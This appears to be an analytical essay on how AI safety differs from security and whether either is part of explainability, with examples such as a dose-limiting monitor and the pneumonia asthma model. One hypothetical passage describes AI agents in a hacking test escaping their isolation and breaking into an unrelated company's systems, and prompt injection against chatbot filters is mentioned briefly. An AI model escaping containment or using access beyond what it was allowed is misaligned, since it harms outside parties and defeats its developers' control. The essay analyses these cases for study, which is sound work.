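Suppose a certain combination of inputs makes the triage tool assign level 5 to a dying patient, and one patient in a million has this combination. A department with 100,000 visits a year would expect to see it once in ten years. An attacker who knew the combination and could alter the records could produce it for every patient. This fault adds very little to the average in the left-hand formula, but it may alone determine the maximum in the right-hand one.

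This contrast has exceptions. Safety engineers also prepare for rare disasters, and some security work concerns average losses. A credit card operator, for instance, may accept some fraud if the fraud and the measures against it cost little compared with revenue.

Intent does not always separate safety from security, because it is often unknown or mixed. Qi and colleagues mention people who give a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and cite the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. In an emergency department, a patient might exaggerate chest pain to be seen sooner. The patient is deliberately deceiving the tool, but few hospitals would call this an attack. The software also cannot determine from the record whether the patient exaggerated, made an honest mistake or is having a heart attack.

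### Assumptions that someone tries to make false

The credit card operator example comes from *Security Science (SecSci)*, a textbook by Pavlovic and Seidel (2025) that gives a different account of what distinguishes security. They write that in every kind of engineering, a system guarantees some function as long as its environment satisfies certain assumptions. For example, a bridge will stand if no vehicle on it exceeds a given weight. Such guarantees are useful when the environment is passive, because the assumptions then stay true for a while. In security, the environment "actively seeks to invalidate the System's assumptions".

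The tested accuracy of a hospital triage tool depends on the vital signs in the record being about as reliable as they were during the test. Nurses sometimes mistype a number, but the test data contained typing errors too, so the accuracy figure already allows for them. An attacker who can edit the record will look for entries whose reliability was taken for granted in the tests. The figure is then still a correct report of the test, but the hospital can no longer use it to judge how accurate the tool is for the patients in the waiting room.

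Pavlovic and Seidel developed this view after seeing experts prove communication protocols secure, only for other experts to find attacks on them. In most cases the proof and the attack were both logically sound, but the attack used something that the proof had left out of its model. Pavlovic and Seidel conclude that every security claim has a lifetime. It holds for a given system and model of the attacker, and it may need revising when attackers find a new approach.

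This account explains why attacks and accidents call for different methods, which intent alone does not explain. It also shows that assumptions can fail without an attacker. If a new disease arrives, the triage tool will be used on patients unlike any in its training data, and its accuracy may drop. Unlike the disease, an attacker would look for the tool's blind spots and switch to another once the hospital had fixed the first.

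The account is less useful for deciding what counts as harm, because it treats a stolen password and a sabotaged brake alike, as failures of an assumption. Safety claims also rest on assumptions, so an attacker can invalidate them too. Zhao describes a self-driving car whose makers argue that they have dealt with every dangerous situation they identified. An attacker who bypasses the check on software updates could install an update that changes how the car perceives the road. The argument for the car's safety would then fail, even though nobody had made a mistake about traffic.

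### Misuse of a working system

None of the three accounts easily covers cases where a person uses a working model to hurt others. Suppose someone asks a chatbot with no restrictions for help with a fraud, and it helps. The model hasn't malfunctioned, and nobody has broken into anything.

Judged by the direction of harm, this is a safety problem, because the system contributes to harm outside itself. Judging by intent gives no clear answer. Lin and colleagues define safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and security as resilience against attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. The plain request fits neither definition, because the user intended the harm but attacked none of these. Their examples of misuse don't include such a request. They assign a chatbot's wrong medical advice to safety, and an attacker's use of prompt injection to get past its filters to security.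 On Pavlovic and Seidel's account, the answer depends on what the developer promised. If the developer called the chatbot harmless on the assumption that its users mean well, the fraudster has made that assumption false.

Whether a failure is classed as a safety or a security problem can affect who is liable. Qi and colleagues suggest that under American law, a company whose model helped to cause harm could be liable if it had no safeguards. But if it had followed best practice and a user got around the safeguards, the user's act might break the causal link between the company and the harm. They stress that the law is unsettled, partly because there is no agreed best practice against such attacks. So a company may have an interest in describing a failure of its safeguards as an attack.

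### A break-in that ends in a crash

If an attacker takes control of a self-driving car and crashes it, the break-in is a security failure because the environment damages the system. The crash is a safety failure because the system then damages its environment. Zhao gives similar examples, including a cyberattack that disables a train's brakes and one that makes a medical device deliver the wrong dose.

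Lin and colleagues also call the crash a safety failure, which fits awkwardly with their definitions. If the attacker wanted the car to crash, the harm was intended, so on a strict reading it should belong entirely to security. But sorting harms by outcome works better here than sorting them by intent, because the crash kills passengers just as a brake failure would, and a safety assessment that left out such crashes would be of little use to them.

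This has led some engineers to treat security as an input to safety. Khlaaf allows that a threat can count as a kind of hazard, so a hazard assessment can include attacks. Bloomfield and colleagues write that "if it is not secure, it is not safe". Zhao takes this to mean that a security problem can defeat the argument that a system is safe, but not that security and safety are the same property. The membership inference attack supports this reading, since it breaches security without changing the ranking of patients. Khlaaf also warns against replacing hazard assessment with threat modelling, which protects a system from its surroundings and isn't designed to measure the harm the system does by itself.

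### A test that gets out

The intruder could also be an AI system. Suppose a developer tests the hacking skills of a group of AI agents that are meant to be isolated. The agents find a way out and break into the computers of a company that has nothing to do with the test. Nobody at the developer told them to do this or wanted it to happen.

This is a safety failure for the developer, because a system it was running harmed an outside company, and a security failure for that company, because intruders got into systems it was protecting. The direction of harm accounts for both classifications, as long as one specifies whose system one means. The developer's agents harmed part of their environment, the second company, while that company's systems were harmed by part of their own environment, the agents.

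Intent is a poor way to classify this event. Lin and colleagues list hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders as adversaries, and none of these is involved. One could call the event an accident, because it came out of a test that went wrong, or an attack, because the agents broke in to reach a goal. Whether software can have intentions in the full sense is a hard question, but the second company doesn't need to answer it before defending itself against agents that search for weaknesses and use them.

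Pavlovic and Seidel's account fits that description, except that they place the adversary in the environment. Here, the developer's test assumed that the agents were isolated, and the agents themselves made that assumption false. This suggests that the developer had a security failure of its own, since the barriers around the test also needed protection and the agents got around them. A developer who tests capable agents may therefore have to treat its own system as a possible attacker.

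### One word or two

Many languages use one word for both safety and security, such as *anquan* in Chinese and *bezopasnost* in Russian. Zhao argues that this causes practical trouble for Chinese engineers. If reviewers of the self-driving car with the malicious update read only of an *anquan* problem, they might recheck the list of traffic hazards and never consider attackers. Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word associated with guarding, for security. Zhao cites examples and standards but doesn't compare engineers who use one word with engineers who use two, so it is unclear how often the shared word leads to errors.

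Although English has separate words for safety and security, researchers disagree about how the two relate. Qi and colleagues cite some researchers who treat security problems as part of AI safety, and a security specialist who treats safety as part of security. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 because, Zhao recounts, the government wanted its work to center on national security and criminal misuse. Zhao takes the renaming as a sign that English speakers know the two words aren't interchangeable. It also shows how easily a topic can move from one category to the other. A criminal who misuses a chatbot harms people outside the system, which is a safety problem if the two are distinguished by the direction of harm, but the institute's new name places it under security.

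The choice between "safety" and "security" matters most when rules or budgets depend on it. Qi and colleagues point to an American research programme on safe learning systems that explicitly excluded work on defending them against adversaries. They also note that the FDA already had risk-management rules for medical devices when it issued guidance in 2014 to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity. Congress followed with a law in 2022. Safety rules had evidently not been enough to make manufacturers deal with attackers. Qi and colleagues also found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times in a 2023 report on language models by Touvron and colleagues, but this is weaker evidence because a report can discuss attacks under the heading of safety.

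Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", which means borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering without its methods and so giving the impression of meeting standards that they don't meet. One of their examples is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that proposals for a "national security safety case" would surprise safety engineers, because safety cases and security cases have historically been separate. Lin and colleagues offer a more charitable history, in which "AI safety" first meant protecting humanity from very powerful future systems and widened as other risks appeared. This explains the loose usage without any intention to mislead. But a hospital that buys a "safe" model could still be misled if it takes the word in the engineers' sense.

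From here on, safety means the absence of unacceptable risk that a system harms people or its surroundings, whether by accident or because of an attack. Security means that a system's protected properties are preserved against people or programs that try to violate them, including AI agents that break in without anyone's orders. Because safety is defined by the outcome and security by the adversary, one event can be a failure of both, as in the hijacked car.

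These definitions leave some borderline cases. Helping a fraudster who broke no safeguard is only a safety failure, though a government might well call it a security matter. The administrator's misdirected list of patients involves no adversary, so it isn't a security failure, but most hospitals would send it to the security team. To apply either definition, someone must also decide what belongs to the system.

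These schemes treat explainability as a part of safety, which is not the place the subset claim would give it. Qi and colleagues list interpretability and explainability among the qualities that make an AI system safe to use, because people who understand a system can notice odd behaviour in time and know how far to trust it. Lin and colleagues include both among the research areas of safety.

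## What it would mean for safety or security to be part of explainability

Whether the subset claim is true depends on what "part of" means, and the phrase has several reasonable meanings.

### Five meanings of "part of"

Someone who says that safety or security is part of explainability could mean any of these:

- Every safe or secure system is explainable. Whales are part of the mammals in this sense, because every whale is a mammal.
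- Being safe or secure is part of what "explainable" means, as being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means.
- Showing that a system is safe or secure consists in explaining it, as showing that a bill is correct consists in adding it up.
- Safety and security work is a branch of explainability work, as heart surgery is a branch of surgery.
- The inclusion runs the other way, and explainability is one requirement within safety and security, as good brakes are one requirement for a roadworthy car.

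If safety is part of what "explainable" means, then every explainable system must be safe, just as every bachelor must be unmarried. In set terms, the explainable systems E would be a subset of the safe systems S (E ⊆ S), and a dangerous system that people can explain perfectly well would be a counterexample. This is easy to confuse with the converse claim that every safe system is explainable (S ⊆ E), which would be refuted by one safe system that nobody can explain. The same reasoning applies to security.

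Testing these two claims requires a fixed definition of "explainable". In most research on the subject, a model is explainable if people can understand how it gets from its inputs to its outputs, so we start with that definition.

### Explainability as a foundation

Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, come close to saying that every safe system is explainable. They compared 18 frameworks and guidelines from academia, governments and companies, and identified six "pillars" of responsible AI: fairness, robustness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety. Other researchers have often counted explainability as another pillar, but Baker and Xiang consider it the foundation of all six and say that responsible AI could not exist without it.

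Baker and Xiang treat explainability as a foundation and safety as one of the separate pillars it supports, so in their account safety is not part of explainability. They separate safety even from robustness, because a robust model could still be designed to do harm. Security is not a pillar, though they discuss attacks under robustness, privacy and safety.

A responsible AI system in their sense has to be transparent, and a system can hardly be transparent if nobody can explain it. Responsible AI would therefore need explainability even if safety alone did not, so their conclusion about responsible AI is also weaker evidence about safety than it might seem.

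For safety alone, Baker and Xiang give examples in which explanations helped. In one study, researchers compared three models that read traffic signs through cameras with faults such as a broken lens, ice or dead pixels. A model based on AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network, performed best with most of the faults. Heat maps of the parts of the image that each model relied on suggested a reason. The AlexNet model used a larger area, so a defect was less likely to hide the details needed to identify the sign. That could help someone design a better model, but ordinary tests had already shown which of the three was the most reliable.

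Another example is a program that detects intruders on a network and explains its alarms so that staff can decide how to respond. The explanations concern the detector, so the AI models it protects may be as opaque as before.

The case for privacy is weaker, and Baker and Xiang themselves call the support indirect. They argue that explanation methods still give useful results after engineers have protected the data, for instance by adding noise. They also report attacks that reconstructed training images or copied a model. These attacks worked on models with and without explanations, but slightly more often on models with explanations.

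*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) gives explanation a similar supporting role. It condenses 47 principles from six documents on AI ethics into five. Four come from medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. The fifth is "explicability", which combines intelligibility (how does it work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?). The paper describes explicability as complementing the other four and making them possible. For example, people can't make sure AI avoids harm unless they understand what harm it is doing.

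This is a claim about what the other principles need, and it keeps them separate. Floridi and colleagues discuss privacy and security under the principle of avoiding harm, not under explicability, even though explicability is broader than explainability. Understanding the harm a system does also does not always require understanding its model. For example, a hospital can learn which patients its triage tool ranked too low by following what happened to them.

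### Four cases

A system that is explainable but not safe or secure, or safe or secure but not explainable, would settle the claims about which systems are explainable and what "explainability" means. The pneumonia model in this table is real, and the other three cases are made up to test these claims.

| Combination | Case | What people understand | What the safety or security depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
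| Safe but unexplained | An opaque network chooses doses of a painkiller, and a simple monitor limits them | The limit, but not the network's choices | The limit |
| Explained but unsafe | A readable model scores pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk | Every term in the model | What the hospital uses the scores for |
| Secure but unexplained | An opaque model runs on a computer that outsiders can't reach | Who can reach the computer, but not the model's predictions | The lack of access |
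| Explained but insecure | An email filter has a published rule that shows how to pass it | The whole rule | How easily a sender can get round the rule |

### An opaque network with a limit on its doses

Suppose a neural network controls a pump that gives a patient a painkiller. Once a minute, the network requests a dose of d milligrams, and nobody can say why it chose that amount. Between the network and the pump is a monitor, a short program that keeps the total for any hour at or below 10 mg. The monitor adds up the doses that the patient received in the previous 59 minutes. If that total is T, the patient now gets:

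$$\min(d,\; 10 - T)$$

If the patient has had 9.4 mg and the network requests 1 mg, the pump delivers 0.6 mg. Whatever the network requests, the new dose can't bring the total above 10 mg. An engineer can prove this from the few lines of the monitor's program without looking at the network's weights. If the hospital replaced the network with a completely different one, the proof would still hold.

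The pump is safe if some further assumptions hold. Doctors must have established that no pattern of doses within the limit can seriously harm this patient, a nurse must be able to help in time if the dose is too small to control the pain, and the pump and its clock must work. The risk is then tolerable even though the network is still a black box, so a system can be safe without an explainable model.

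The monitor works because the danger corresponds to a quantity that a program can measure and limit. Triage is harder to protect this way. A monitor could move every patient with very low oxygen saturation up to level 2, but some seriously ill patients have normal oxygen saturation. To catch every dangerous ranking, the monitor would have to be better at triage than the tool. The pump is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every safe system is explainable, but it doesn't show that engineers can make most opaque systems safe with a simple limit.

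### A readable model that was dangerous to use

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one program learned the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

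The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have denied patients with asthma that treatment.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. The model adds up terms that each depend on only one or two inputs:

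$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to a scale on which the terms can be added. β₀ is a constant. Each f_j shows how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and a doctor can read it as a graph. Each f_ij does the same for a pair of inputs, and a doctor can read it as a heat map. The model has 46 single inputs and 10 pairs, so a doctor could look through all 56 graphs.

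The graph for asthma contained the old mistake that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and a doctor could see this at a glance. Until someone deleted the term or redrew the graph, the model was explainable but unsafe for deciding whom to admit. It was also slightly more accurate than the other models in the comparison. Accuracy tests couldn't expose the danger, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care as those in the training data.

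The story also shows what explainability can do for safety, since people found the danger by reading a model. The original project's neural networks predicted deaths more accurately, but the researchers decided not to try them on patients. They knew how to correct the networks' treatment of asthma, but they worried about similar mistakes they couldn't see. For instance, a network might have learned to send pregnant women home.

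Even so, finding the mistake didn't correct it, and the graphs alone didn't show which terms were mistakes. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before changing the model. They would have to find out how hospitals had treated the patients, which the graphs don't show.

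In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) adds that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to make decisions about treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and asthma patients who get that care do die less often. The model and its graphs are the same in both uses, and a reader could understand them equally well, but the danger to patients differs. Safety therefore can't be part of what "explainable" means.

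### An isolated model and a published filter

A system can also be secure without being explainable, and its security can change while its explainability stays the same. Suppose a hospital trains a large neural network on its own carefully checked records and keeps both on an offline computer in a locked room that only two trusted employees may enter. Nobody understands the model's predictions, but the system is secure against outsiders because they can't read the records, alter the model or switch it off. If an employee connected the computer to the internet, the system might stop being secure within the hour, although the model and everyone's understanding of it would not have changed.

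Suppose the hospital's email filter blocks any outside message that contains both a link and the word "password". The hospital publishes the rule so that people know why their messages didn't arrive. A fraudster reads it, writes "passcode" instead, and gets through. The filter is about as explainable as software can be, but publishing the explanation helps the fraudster evade it.

Publishing a rule isn't always so harmful. A doctor who protects prescriptions with a message authentication code can tell everyone how the method works, as long as the key stays secret. The filter has no key, so anyone who knows the rule can get around it. If the hospital had kept the rule secret, the filter would still have had this weakness, but the fraudster would have needed some trial and error to find it.

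The isolated computer is a counterexample to the claim that every secure system is explainable, and the email filter is a counterexample to the claim that security is part of what "explainable" means. The pump and the pneumonia model are counterexamples to the same two claims about safety. All four work as counterexamples at least if explaining a system means explaining its model.

### Someone still has to understand the monitor

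A defender of the subset claim can reasonably reply that the pump isn't really unexplained. Someone had to understand the monitor, the pump and the drug before calling the pump safe, because otherwise the hospital would be relying on luck. Someone also had to understand the locked room before calling the isolated model secure.

That is a fair description of what the hospital needs to know, but the claim is now about explaining the system rather than the model. The subset claim was most persuasive for networks that engineers can't read, but the proof about the pump doesn't explain the network. The proof holds for any network, including one that requests doses at random.

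The new claim may also be too easy to satisfy. Under software engineers' definition, a system can be explainable with respect to almost any fact about it. Every system known to be safe is then explainable in some respect, but so is every system known to be dangerous, since people must understand something about a system to know that it is dangerous.

To avoid this, the defender has to specify what people must understand. For the pump, that would include the largest possible dose, the drug's effects and the ways the monitor could fail, but not the network's reasons for requesting 0.3 mg at 2:05. Drawing up this list requires asking how the pump could hurt the patient, which is a hazard analysis. For the isolated computer, it requires asking who might want to get in and how. The explanation covers the right facts only because safety and security engineers have worked out which facts matter.

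A system can also be safe without anyone knowing that it is. If the hospital lost the proof and everyone who understood the monitor retired, the monitor would still limit the next dose. The hospital would be unwise to keep using a pump that nobody understood, but the patient would be in no more danger that day than the day before. The defender's reply is about how people come to know that a system is safe, so it supports the claim that showing a system to be safe consists in explaining it.

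### Systems said to need no explanation

Real systems would make the three constructed cases more convincing. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, say that some systems don't need to be interpretable, that is, explainable in terms people understand. Their examples are ad servers, machines that sort mail by postal code, and systems that keep aircraft from colliding.

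They give two conditions under which people can do without an explanation. Either a bad result has no significant consequences, or people have studied the problem and tested the solution in practice so thoroughly that they trust it, even if it isn't perfect. Showing an advertisement to the wrong person seems to meet the first condition. An aircraft collision clearly doesn't, so collision-avoidance systems would have to meet the second.

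The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) accepts both conditions as generally sound but disputes all three examples. The public wants to know how advertisers build profiles of people. Engineers may need explanations to debug a mail sorter or find security risks in it. An aviation company must be in control of every situation that might arise, and explanations help with that. The book says that the list leaves out the recipients of explanations, and that somebody wants an explanation for almost any topic.

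They are right that Doshi-Velez and Kim don't say who could do without the explanation. An engineer who repairs a mail sorter might need to know how it reads a postal code, even though a letter-writer doesn't. But some of these objections show only that an explanation would be useful or welcome. A mail sorter could be safe for the people around it even if its engineers took twice as long to debug it without an explanation.

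The aircraft example is more difficult for both sides. Passengers rely on collision avoidance without any explanation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim's conditions allow. But the engineers who approved the system may still understand how it works, so it isn't a real-life version of the pump. Mucsányi and colleagues also don't rule out that the company could gain the control it needs without explanations, for example through tests and limits on what the system may do.

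Another passage in Doshi-Velez and Kim better supports a separation. They point out that researchers on fairness and privacy have formally defined their goals and made progress on them without needing interpretability. If engineers can define what it means for a method to protect people's data, they can try to prove that it does, much as the engineer proved the limit on the pump.

### What would settle the remaining claims

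The four cases don't settle whether showing that a system is safe or secure consists in explaining it. That depends on how people find dangers and rule them out, and the examples so far support different answers. Tests alone revealed that triage models could misjudge frequent visitors, but researchers found the asthma problem by reading a model, and accuracy tests would have missed it.

More generally, Mucsányi and colleagues write that developers can either keep adding tests for new situations or first find out which input features a model relies on and then correct it. They expect the second approach to scale better, because no list of tests covers everything. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly argue for interpretability on the grounds that no one can list every way a complex system can fail. To assess these arguments, one would need to know how often explanations reveal dangers that tests miss,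 how often they mislead people, and whether limits like the pump's can cover the remaining dangers.

Whether safety and security work is a branch of explainability work depends on what it involves. Some of it goes beyond explaining. Someone had to delete or redraw the asthma term after reading it, and the hospital with the email filter needs a better filter more than a better explanation. People who see the work as a branch of explainability could answer that most of the effort goes into finding out what is wrong, and that the repair is the easy part. That may be true of some systems, but showing it would require comparing what safety engineers, security engineers and explainability researchers do.

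The reverse claim, that explainability is one requirement within safety and security, also needs evidence. The pump example shows that explainability isn't required for every system, if it means explaining the model. For other systems, one would have to show that explanations make people safer or attacks harder, and that no simpler measure would work as well. Even where safety or security requires explainability, it can serve other purposes too. The applicant whom the lender turned down may want to know why, even though the lender's model has endangered nobody and hasn't been attacked.

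## The argument that safety depends on explanation

One argument for giving explanation a central place in safety starts from what engineers can't do:

1. Nobody can write down everything that a complex task requires.
2. Nobody can test a system in every situation it might meet.
3. Confidence that the system is safe must therefore rest partly on the reasons for its behaviour.
4. Explanations supply those reasons.

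If this is right, showing that a complex system is safe depends partly on explaining it. This claim is weaker than the subset claim, but hospitals and regulators would still need explanations.

### Requirements that nobody can write down

The argument starts with Doshi-Velez and Kim, who trace the need for interpretability to problems that have been stated incompletely. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. A missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and use it in their calculations. When something is missing from the problem statement, nobody has a figure for the resulting error. For example, a clinical system might aim for the best control of cholesterol and ignore whether patients will keep taking the medicine. More cholesterol readings would make its predictions more precise but would not reveal this omission.

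In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) finds the same difficulty in self-driving cars. Even a requirement that sounds as clear as "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves engineers to decide what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how well hidden a pedestrian may be, and how many times in a row the car can miss one before it does something dangerous. Burton thinks a complete list of correct outputs is infeasible for all but the most trivial uses of machine learning.

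Safety may not need a complete list, though. Burton recommends a contract between the system and its surroundings:

$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

Here, I is the set of possible inputs and M(i) is the system's output for input i. The formula means that whenever an input meets the assumptions A, the output must meet the guarantees G. The painkiller pump with an hourly limit had this kind of contract. Its engineers could guarantee a maximum dose without knowing the best dose for each patient.

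A contract makes the task easier but doesn't remove the incompleteness, because someone still has to argue that the guarantees leave out nothing important. For example, a limit on the dose wouldn't protect the patient who stops taking the cholesterol medicine. Engineers no longer have to list all the right answers, but they do have to list the dangers, and they can't be sure the list is complete.

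### Situations that nobody has tested

Burton accepts that engineers can't prove that a realistic system meets such a contract for every input. They can instead estimate how often the system breaks it. An opponent of the argument might say that this is enough, because a manufacturer doesn't have to test every situation if its tests are a fair sample, just as pollsters don't have to ask every voter.

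When tests are independent and resemble real use, a system that fails with probability p in each case passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a million, a manufacturer needs this probability to be at most 5% when p is one in a million. That takes about 3 million tests without a failure, but a computer can run through recorded cases quickly.

Making the tests resemble real use is harder. Burton points out that nobody knows exactly how often each situation occurs on the road, and that failures are concentrated in conditions that expose a weakness in the model. Three million tests on dry roads are poor evidence of safety on ice, and a manufacturer can't make sure its tests include a condition it has never thought of.

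A larger sample also doesn't help when the measure of success is wrong. Testing the pneumonia model on ten times as many patients from the same hospitals would only have made people more confident that asthma lowers the risk of death. Tests provide evidence about how a system will behave in similar situations, but they can't show that they measure the wrong thing. The premise about testing is therefore strongest when combined with the premise about requirements.

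### Finding the worst case in a readable model

If tests leave gaps, a readable model might let engineers fill some of them. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turn this idea into a calculation. They compare a model f with a reference model f₀ that people already regard as safe, and look for the input on which the two differ most:

$$\max_{x \in C} D(f(x), f_0(x))$$

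D measures the difference between two outputs. C, the certification set, should contain every input that the model might receive, however unlikely. Wei and colleagues give the example of a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. The calculation gives the model's maximum deviation from the reference.

Suppose a model sets a drug's dose for small children by weight. It gives 4 mg to children weighing from 4 kg up to 10 kg, and 9 mg to those weighing from 10 kg to 20 kg. Doctors trust an older rule of 0.5 mg per kilogram, so f₀(x) = 0.5x.

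| Child's weight | Model's dose | Reference dose | Difference | Model's dose ÷ reference dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | 4 mg | 2 mg | 2 mg | 2.0 |
| 8 kg | 4 mg | 4 mg | 0 mg | 1.0 |
| Just under 10 kg | 4 mg | Almost 5 mg | Almost 1 mg | About 0.8 |
| 10 kg | 9 mg | 5 mg | 4 mg | 1.8 |
| 18 kg | 9 mg | 9 mg | 0 mg | 1.0 |
| 20 kg | 9 mg | 10 mg | 1 mg | 0.9 |

Within each branch, the model's dose stays the same while the reference dose rises steadily, so the largest difference between them is at one end of the branch. It is 2 mg in the lower branch and 4 mg in the upper one, where a child of 10 kg gets 9 mg instead of 5 mg. An engineer who can read the model only has to check the ends of the two branches. An engineer who can only run it might try weights of 5, 8, 12, 16 and 19 kg, and would find a largest difference of 3 mg. More trials would get closer to the maximum, but they could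 never rule out a larger difference at some weight in between.

The same approach works on larger models. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input and gives a fixed output for each combination of results. If f is a tree with 20 outputs and f₀ is a tree with 10, a program needs at most 200 comparisons to find the maximum deviation over every possible input. Wei and colleagues also have exact methods for models that add up one term per input. For large collections of trees, which people generally don't consider readable, their methods can still calculate useful upper limits on the deviation. Their methods for black boxes give looser guarantees.

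This is good evidence that readable models make one kind of safety check easier, but it supports the argument less than it might seem to. The check is harder for opaque models, but sometimes still possible. Also, a program does the searching by using the model's simple structure, so nobody has to understand the model, whereas explainability is about what people can understand.

The result also depends on choices that no explanation of the model contains. If the clinic might treat children of up to 40 kg, C has to include them. If the model would still give them 9 mg, the maximum deviation is then 11 mg, because a child of 40 kg should get 20 mg. If doctors decide that children with kidney disease should get only half the usual dose, the reference for these children becomes 0.25x and the deviation at 10 kg rises to 6.5 mg. If D measures the ratio of the doses, the worst case changes from the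 child of 10 kg to the baby of 4 kg, who gets twice the reference dose.

Wei and colleagues suggest several sources for the reference: an established scoring system, a readable model that experts have checked, or a product that has been in use for a long time. Any of these could contain a mistake. If the reference for a new pneumonia model were an older one trained on the same records, both might wrongly treat asthma as a good sign, and the deviation would be small. A large deviation could mean that the new model is dangerous or that it has found a useful pattern the reference lacks. Wei and colleagues treat it as a reason to investigate, and they care as much about where it occurs as about how large it is.

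### Krishnan's objection

If tests aren't enough to show that a system is safe, they can be supplemented with evidence other than explanations of its behaviour. Burton combines measured failure rates with targeted tests of a model's weaknesses, inspection of the network, formal proofs of particular properties, and evidence that safeguards catch errors during use. Of these, only inspection is clearly a way of explaining the model. In Burton's scheme, a lack of explainability makes the causes of failures harder to analyse and limits some safeguards, but it doesn't rule out a convincing argument for safety.

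Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) goes further. According to Buijsman's *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (2023), Krishnan argues that people can achieve the purposes interpretability is supposed to serve in other ways. To decide whether to believe a model, they can measure how often it is right. Krishnan appeals here to reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. To check for discrimination, people can examine the training data and compare the results for different groups. If a doctor and a model disagree, they can test which features the model responds to. Interpretability may be useful for some of these purposes, but Krishnan considers it one tool among many.

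Medicine offers some support for this view. London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Clinical trials are better evidence for a treatment than a theory of how it works, and London warns that some persuasive theories have led doctors to harm patients. Buijsman replies by distinguishing a drug from the decision to prescribe it. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain the decision to prescribe it, for example by pointing out that it has helped similar patients. But a hospital could give much the same reason for using an opaque triage tool that had ranked similar patients correctly, so this reply is not very convincing.

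Buijsman's better reply concerns individual cases. A model that is usually right may still be wrong about an unusual patient. Krishnan could recommend outlier detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data. Suppose it flags an athlete with a resting heart rate of 38 and a 104-year-old with a broken wrist. The model may have handled one sensibly and the other badly, and the flag doesn't show which. A doctor who saw that the model had treated the athlete's slow pulse as a sign of heart failure could correct that ranking. The hospital could also send both patients to a doctor without explaining the model's output, which would work well if flags were rare but not if they came every few minutes.

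Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, suggest that interpretability, like money, may be useful for many purposes. This comparison is more persuasive when combined with the incompleteness premise, since people keep some money because they don't know what they will need to buy. Krishnan's alternatives work best when people already know what they are looking for. To compare a model's results for different groups, for instance, someone has to choose the groups. But a doctor who reads the model can notice a danger that nobody had thought to test for, as happened with asthma.

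This is probably the strongest reply to Krishnan on safety, but it shows only that explanation is valuable, not that it is indispensable. A trial in which the pneumonia model decided whom to admit might also have exposed the danger, though only after patients with asthma had been harmed. Buijsman doesn't claim to have shown that anyone should require explanations, and suspects that it is partly an empirical question whether people spot more mistakes when they understand a model's output.

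### Whether people can recognise a bad reason

Explanations help with safety only if people can tell good reasons from bad ones. Robbins, as Buijsman recounts, sees a Catch-22 in this, because someone who knows which considerations are acceptable could write them into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning. This is especially awkward for the incompleteness argument, which starts from the premise that nobody can write down what a task requires, but then relies on people to notice when a system's reasons conflict with those requirements.

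Buijsman answers that people can often judge what they can't define. Most people can recognise a cat or a good driver, but few could write a rule for doing so. Similarly, a doctor could see that the pneumonia model was wrong about asthma without being able to build a better one. This seems right, but it means that explanations are most useful where the reader already has good judgement, and less useful where a model has found a pattern that experts don't recognise and can't easily dismiss.

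The explanation itself may also be wrong. Durán and Jongsma argue that if a second program explains the first, people need a reason to trust the second program, then a reason to trust whatever justifies that trust, and so on without end. Buijsman thinks this chain can end. A counterfactual explanation, for instance, makes a narrow claim that anyone can check by changing the input and running the model again. But a narrow claim may leave out the danger. Wei and colleagues describe the concern that a post-hoc explanation can make an unusual case look harmless even though the model handles it disastrously.

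### Apartment prices and unnoticed mistakes

Even an accurate explanation has to help the person who reads it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. They used a formula simple enough to display in full, which estimated New York apartment prices by adding up amounts for features such as floor space and bathrooms.

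The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw the formula, some saw only its predictions, and a control group had no model. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments, and every version of the model made the same predictions for all the ordinary ones. After practising on ten apartments, participants with a model went through twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

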